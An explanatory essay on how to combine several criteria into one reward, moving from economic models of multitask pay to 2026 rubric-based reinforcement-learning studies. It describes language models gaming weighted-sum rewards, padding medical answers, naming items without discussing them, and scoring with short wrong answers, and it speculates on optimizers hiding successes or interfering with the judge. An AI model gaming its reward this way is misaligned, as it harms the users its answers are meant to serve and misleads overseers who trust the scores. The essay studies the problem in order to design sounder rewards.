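A formula can rank existing countries sensibly and still contain trade-offs that nobody would accept. A government can use the ranking and ignore the trade-offs because it has other goals, but an optimizer with the index as its only objective would act on them. It would give up years of life for very little income only while income was near the minimum, since at an income of $1,630 and the same life expectancy a year is worth about $140. But the people who lost those years would not get them back. Besides checking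 that the formula ranks familiar cases correctly, a designer should work out the exchange rates where each component of the index is near zero, as Ravallion did.

Kaliszewski (2024), in *On non-Pareto efficiency*, re-ranks the top 20 countries in the 2022 index under other rules. When each country is scored by its lowest component, Iceland replaces Switzerland in first place, the United Kingdom rises from 18th to 7th, and Hong Kong falls from 4th to 14th because its education score is low. Kaliszewski also considers rules under which improving one component can lower a country's score if it makes the country less balanced. The most extreme of these rules scores a country by its lowest component minus the average of its components, and it ranks the United Kingdom second.

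That last rule would be a dangerous objective, whatever its merits for ranking. A country with zero on all three components is perfectly balanced, so it would score higher than Iceland. An optimizer could therefore reach the top score by reducing all three components to zero.

### Paying people for several tasks

Employers face a version of the designer's problem. They often want several things done together, while a worker can put all their effort into whichever task pays best. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students the answers.)

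Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home-remodeling contract has the same structure as the product rule, because a job done without any care is worth nothing, even if it is finished on time. The client can measure timeliness but not care or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay in proportion to measured performance, the best is a fixed wage with no bonus.

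Suppose the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed, and the contractor is content to work 40 hours for a fixed wage. If the homeowner asks for an even split, the job is worth 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for speed might persuade the contractor to work 50 hours, but all of them would go to speed, so the job would be worth 50 × 0 = 0 despite the extra hours.

A powerful optimizer also has an incentive to neglect unmeasured work, and it would find more ways than any contractor to gain speed by taking less care. Multiplying the listed goods together doesn't remove that incentive, because the essential good is not on the list. The fixed wage works for people because they will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it, so they follow the employer's wishes. It wouldn't work for an optimizer, which has no reason to do anything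 useful if its score is the same whatever it does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, and restricting outside activities when performance is hard to measure. A designer could likewise assign the measurable goal and the unmeasured goods to separate systems, each with its own budget. That would protect the unmeasured goods only as long as the system with the measurable goal could not take the other system's resources.

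When the employer can measure every task, it can make pay depend on doing them together. *Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) studies tasks that compete for the worker's effort but are worth more to the employer in combination. It finds that the best pay scheme must make the worker see the tasks as complements too, which it does by reserving large rewards for success at several of them.

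Suppose a worker's chance of succeeding at each of two tasks equals the share of effort they put into it. If each success pays $10, expected pay is $10 however the worker divides their effort, so even a slight preference for one task would make them drop the other. If the employer instead pays $40 only if both tasks succeed, the worker has a reason to do both, because expected pay is $10 for an even split, $6.40 for a split of 80 to 20, and zero for specializing.

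This result transfers to an optimizer better than the fixed wage does, because it does not depend on the agent having goodwill or getting tired. It is the product rule applied to chances of success, and it works on anything that maximizes expected reward, but the employer must still recognize real success. MacDonald and Marx also find that the best scheme is typically nonmonotone, so more success does not always bring more pay. A worker may have few ways to exploit that, but an optimizer would conceal or undo any success that lowered its score.

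### Hiding the weights

Another way to stop people from concentrating on one measure is to hide which measure will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, so that candidates would study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite American law schools as an example of what can happen when the weights are known. The schools knew the weights in a published ranking and cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores.

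In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one takes less effort, but the employer does not. If the employer pays equally for both, the worker does only the easier one. An employer who knew which task was harder could pay proportionately more for it, making the worker willing to do both. Without that knowledge, no choice of published weights will make both kinds of worker divide their effort, even if the employer offers a menu of contracts. That part of the argument applies more strongly to a very capable optimizer, which would know far more than its designer about how hard each good is to produce.

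Ederer and colleagues then let the employer commit to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favoring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of both tasks, to avoid having done nothing on the one the chosen formula favors. The employer has to compensate the worker for that risk, so the scheme is worthwhile only if the worker dislikes risk strongly enough and the tasks are worth enough more together than apart. The scheme also has no effect in MacDonald and Marx's setting, where effort changes the chance of success rather than the amount produced.

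Most of this protection disappears if the optimizer maximizes its expected score. It is then indifferent to risk in the score, so it treats an even chance of two sets of weights as it would their average. It is maximizing a weighted sum again, like Armstrong's robot with its two candidate rewards, and goes to a corner. A capable optimizer might also discover the hidden weights or interfere with the random choice.

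A designer could make the optimizer averse to risk by having it maximize the expected logarithm of its reward. If the reward is the amount of one good, chosen at random from the four with equal probability, the optimizer spends a quarter of its budget on each. It divides the budget the same way when its objective is the product of the four amounts. The logarithm produces this balance, so the designer does not need to keep the choice of good secret.

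## Testing an aggregation rule by training a model on it

Developers can compare aggregation rules by training copies of one language model on the same criteria, combining the criteria differently for each copy, and seeing how the copies behave. Several teams ran similar experiments in 2026, many of them on a training method that turns a checklist into a weighted sum.

### From a checklist to a reward

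A program can check whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem is right, but no program can do this for medical advice or an essay. For such tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

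Criteria that describe things to avoid have negative weights, which lower the numerator but don't count toward the denominator. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10, noting that the pain followed an accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury is worth 7. On these three criteria, a response that meets only the last two scores 15, while one that lists only the warning signs scores 10. Under the rule that training favors the most weight per unit of effort, it should favor easy criteria over hard ones of similar weight.

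*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose the judge gives graded scores, typically 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 or 0.4 on another. Meeting the first criterion then raises the sum four times as much as meeting the second. Counting yes-or-no verdicts avoids this but leaves many responses tied.

### Higher scores and worse answers

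A fair test of aggregation rules compares models trained with the same criteria and algorithm but different rules, scoring them on criteria kept out of training. The training reward can't show which rule is better, because each rule defines its own reward and training usually raises it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this test mainly to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, after 300 steps of training on medical questions. It reports two scores out of 100 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Rubric coverage uses detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness uses physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and easy to find. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the responses for both scores.

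With the usual additive reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. All three training runs showed this pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter experiment and tracked appropriateness during training, it fell by 32 points, 20 of them within the first 50 steps.

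In one test, the user's whole message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. Judges that were not given a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in about two-thirds of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

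### Length, judges, penalties and weights

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before, which may have lowered their appropriateness score. When the researchers halved the maximum response length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1.

The choice of judge doesn't explain the loss either. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it gave much lower scores. Scores from Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, showed a loss of only 8 points, so a developer who evaluated the model with such a judge would have seen much less of the damage.

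The researchers also tried penalizing departures from the starting model (a KL penalty). A strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little. Weaker penalties reduced the gain in coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9.

Better weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the sum, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness was still 25.3. The Inada study lacked this control.

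### Grouping the same criteria

The researchers then divided each question's criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups without changing their wording. Each group has the combined weight of its criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of groups completed.

The proposed method, ProRubric, uses the same groups but rewrites each as a short description with a failure clause, which specifies something that fails the whole group whatever else the response contains. In the car accident example, the group about recognizing emergencies fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. In another variant, the judge reads the whole original checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10.

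| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, and every run with groups beat every run with the weighted sum. This is the experiment's best evidence that the aggregation rule matters. ProRubric's results are weaker evidence because it also changes the text that the judge reads.

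The overall score did as well as ProRubric without requiring any set of criteria to be met together, which complicates the argument for joint requirements. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well, at 36.3. The researchers therefore don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are best. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns a fixed amount on its own.

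### What a criterion is worth inside a group

Suppose a group has three criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The model then meets all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Improving one criterion raises this probability at a rate equal to the product of the other two probabilities. The table gives these rates as shares of the group's weight, next to the rates for an equally weighted sum.

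| Criterion | Current probability | Rate in a group | Rate in a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either easy one | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.33 |
| The hard one | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.33 |

Raising the hard criterion from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.081 of the group's weight, while raising an easy one from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.018. Under the sum, each change adds 0.033. Grouping therefore favors improving the hard criterion unless that takes more than 4.5 times as much effort.

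The advantage shrinks when several criteria are hard. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, improving a hard criterion is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, less than under the sum, and the model completes the group only 3.6% of the time. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If the model writes eight responses, there is a 75% chance that none completes the group. When the researchers put all of a question's criteria into one group, all eight responses received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets. Appropriateness was 36.9, as good as with several groups, but coverage fell to 33.5.

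Real criteria are rarely independent. A response that handles one part of an emergency well probably handles the others well too, so the probability of meeting every criterion in a group is higher than the product of the individual probabilities.

### Testing the reward before training

Anyone can look for a bad incentive before training a model on it. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that resembled the trained model's habits, and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

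| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, a model could gain a net 6 points or so by deleting the key advice and naming one more item. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test.

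Deleting the key advice lowers the reward only slightly, even under the grouped rewards. This is probably because, under the incentive formula, an answer that already fails a group for another reason has no credit in that group to lose. So a joint requirement protects an important criterion only once the model can meet the others.

### Why the recovery was partial

Every 4B model trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so a response can score higher by completing another group even if the extra material makes it less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric-trained model's answers over the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

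Part of the problem was a missing criterion. The researchers added one that asked the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, with a weight between a fifth and a half of all the others combined:

| Reward | Appropriateness without it | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

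Adding this criterion to the plain sum helped about as much as grouping the original criteria. The two gains were largely additive, so the original reward seems to have had both a flawed aggregation rule and an incomplete list of criteria. However, the new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so these scores are a weaker test than the others.

The researchers got better results still by training the same model to copy existing responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage matched ProRubric's, but accuracy on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points. Using a rubric score to choose among six responses may help, while training a model to maximize it over hundreds of steps may do harm, which would support weaker optimization. But the improvement may instead have come from copying responses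 that were better than any the untrained model could write.

The models trained on the other subjects did not all collapse. The researchers trained a separate model for each subject and scored these models on four general criteria, such as whether a response includes only material that helps. The table shows how each model's appropriateness changed from that of the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
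|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Many of the medical criteria check whether a response mentions something, so naming items is an easy way to score. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item did not measurably raise the score. Science answers still lost focus because adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward. Adding such material also raised the reward in writing, yet writing improved, and the researchers can't explain why. The subjects also differ in the number and type of criteria, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

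The science results also give less support to the claim about aggregation. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording, or giving one overall score, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so much of its gain probably came from rewriting the criteria. The judges disagreed about whether the science answers had become worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. ProRubric can also be the wrong choice when completeness is the goal. It scored slightly below the weighted sum on a benchmark of research questions that rewards broad coverage.

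### Gates, moving weights and missing criteria

Other studies from 2026 change different parts of the reward:

- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, add a gate to the weighted sum. A response scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them.
- *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* keeps a weighted sum but raises the weight of rewards that are low, unstable or not improving.
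- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, put each reward on a common scale and reduce the weight of any that is near its maximum.
- Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compare nine existing ways of combining objectives and propose a weighted sum that adjusts its weights during training.
- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the weighted sum but leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step.

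In the table, the baseline is a reward for the correct final answer in the first row and a fixed weighted sum in every other row.

| Study | Measure | Comparison | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Average over 15 image-and-text benchmarks, for three training sets | 76.4, 76.4, 77.4 | 77.7, 78.1, 78.2 |
| *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* | Accuracy in mathematics | 37.5 | 60.7 |
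| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy in mathematics | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| Lu and Jiang | Accuracy in mathematics | 35.8 | 43.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Stronger judge's score in science and medicine | 50.4, 28.2 | 57.4, 30.1 |

Of these five proposals, only the gate stops a surplus on some criteria from making up for failure on another. But Yu and colleagues also changed how they verified criteria, what the judge could see and how they scaled the scores. They did not test the gate by itself, so their gains provide little evidence about the effect of gating.

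Other developers have built similar rules. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a whole dimension of the rubric a penalty score if the agent violates any non-negotiable criterion in that dimension, then adds up the dimensions. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the flat checklist with a graph of dependencies, so a response gets less credit for a step whose prerequisites it has not met.

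### When short wrong answers score well

In the mathematics experiment where accuracy fell to 37.5%, the model had scored 55.9% before training. The reward gave one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length, so a short, correctly formatted wrong answer earned 2 points out of 3. Suppose a long attempt either succeeds and earns 3 points or runs out of space and earns nothing. It earns more on average than the short wrong answer only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, and the untrained model solved just 26% of the hardest set of problems. Doubling the weight on accuracy lowers the threshold to one-half. Training with those weights held fixed gave an accuracy of 45.9%, still below the untrained model's score.

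The fixed sum did better by its own standard, the plain average of accuracy, format and length, with a score of 75.4 against 66.8 for the method that adjusts the weights. A designer who still considers the fixed sum's result a failure must think that correctness matters more than the weights implied, or that neat formatting is worth little when the answer is wrong. The training algorithm also mattered. Two other algorithms reached 52.5% and 54.3% with the same three rewards and equal fixed weights, so the aggregation rule alone can't explain the fall to 37.5%.

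Raising the weight of rewards that lag behind works much like applying diminishing returns to each reward's average. Wang and colleagues multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's average as a fraction of its maximum and γ controls the strength of the discount. If γ is 0.75, a format reward averaging 95% of its maximum keeps 11% of its weight, and an accuracy reward averaging 50% keeps 59%.

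The common scale accounts for much of their improvement. In the table's comparison, the plain sum reached 33.2%, adding rewards on a common scale reached 42.6%, and also discounting the nearly full ones reached 49.9%. The untrained model had scored 47.8%, with answers more than twice as long. Like the minimum, the discount has a weakness when a reading is stuck. If a faulty measure keeps a reward low, that reward keeps most of its weight even if the model can do little to improve it.

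### When the rule matters less than the model

Lu and Jiang's comparison shows that results can depend heavily on the model being trained. They trained three small models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in mathematics, using ten methods on each. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, on which nearly every method had this problem, including a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum had it.

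One of the Qwen2.5 models reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained for accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained on the sum of all three objectives. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from combining the objectives rather than from unstable training.

Lu and Jiang show that a small training step raises an objective only if responses with higher total scores also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose half the responses are long and correct, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0 for both conciseness and clarity, while the other half are short, clear and wrong, scoring 0, 1 and 1. The totals are 1 and 2. The covariance between accuracy and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 2) = −0.25, so a small step that raises the total lowers accuracy.

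This condition applies only to the next step, and it did not predict the decline in their mathematics runs, where the covariance was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts. In a summarization task, their method for adjusting the weights did not stop a model trained for coverage and faithfulness from cutting its summaries from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4. The summaries became more faithful but covered almost nothing.

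### Random rubrics and a stronger judge

Yang and colleagues isolate a different fault by having two judges apply the same criteria. GPT-4o mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded responses only for evaluation. When an 8B model trained on the full medical rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Because the criteria were identical, this looks like gaming of the measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, a single judge's scores rose on one set of criteria and fell on another.

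Leaving out about half the criteria at random reduced the later decline. Averaged over the random choices, the training signal is still the same weighted sum apart from its scale, so an optimizer that maximized its expected score would ignore the randomness, as it would ignore Ederer and colleagues' hidden weights. The benefit must come from how the training algorithm learns. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns a reward on some steps and not others, so the model may learn it more slowly, although Yang and colleagues treat this explanation as intuition. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the stronger judge's medical score from 28.2% with unchanged weights to 27.0%.

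### What small models can show about strong optimizers

These experiments used models with about 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The medical result held at both sizes tested, with the weighted sum lowering appropriateness by 28 points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model. ProRubric recovered 38% of the loss in the smaller model and about half in the larger, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A more capable model would meet the hard criteria more easily, so it would gain less by replacing them with easy ones. It would also be better at finding bad responses that the judge scores highly.

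A second limit is the accuracy of the judges. On a set of responses that physicians had also graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 to their 0.65 on a measure with a maximum of 1. It did worse on questions about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 to their 0.57, which matters because long answers were a large part of what went wrong in the medical experiment. Agreement on ordinary responses also doesn't show how accurately the judge would grade responses that strong optimization had shaped to exploit its errors. Joint requirements give little protection if the judge returns a single verdict for the whole group, because one mistake then earns the response all of the group's weight.

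The terms in these rewards are also criteria for judging answers rather than goods in the world. The medical model could add another paragraph with almost no penalty, so it did not have to sacrifice one criterion to meet another, as the optimizer with 100 hours had to sacrifice knowledge for happiness. Its overall coverage rose, and much of what it lost was focus and clarity, which were barely in the rubric. The medical experiment is therefore a better test of compensation and missing goods than of corner solutions. The mathematics experiments come closer to a real budget, because a length limit forced the model to trade careful reasoning for brevity. The model could not gather resources or take over the judge's computer in any of these experiments.

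Failures in these experiments carry over to stronger optimizers more readily than successes do. If a 4B model can find a shortcut in 50 training steps, a designer should expect a stronger optimizer to be able to find it too, but a rule that holds up against a small model may still fail against a stronger one. Results from the edit test carry over more easily because it tests the objective rather than the model. A designer could describe a good world, then remove its friendships or add a million paintings, and see whether the score rises. This test can reveal only the shortcuts that the designer thinks to try.
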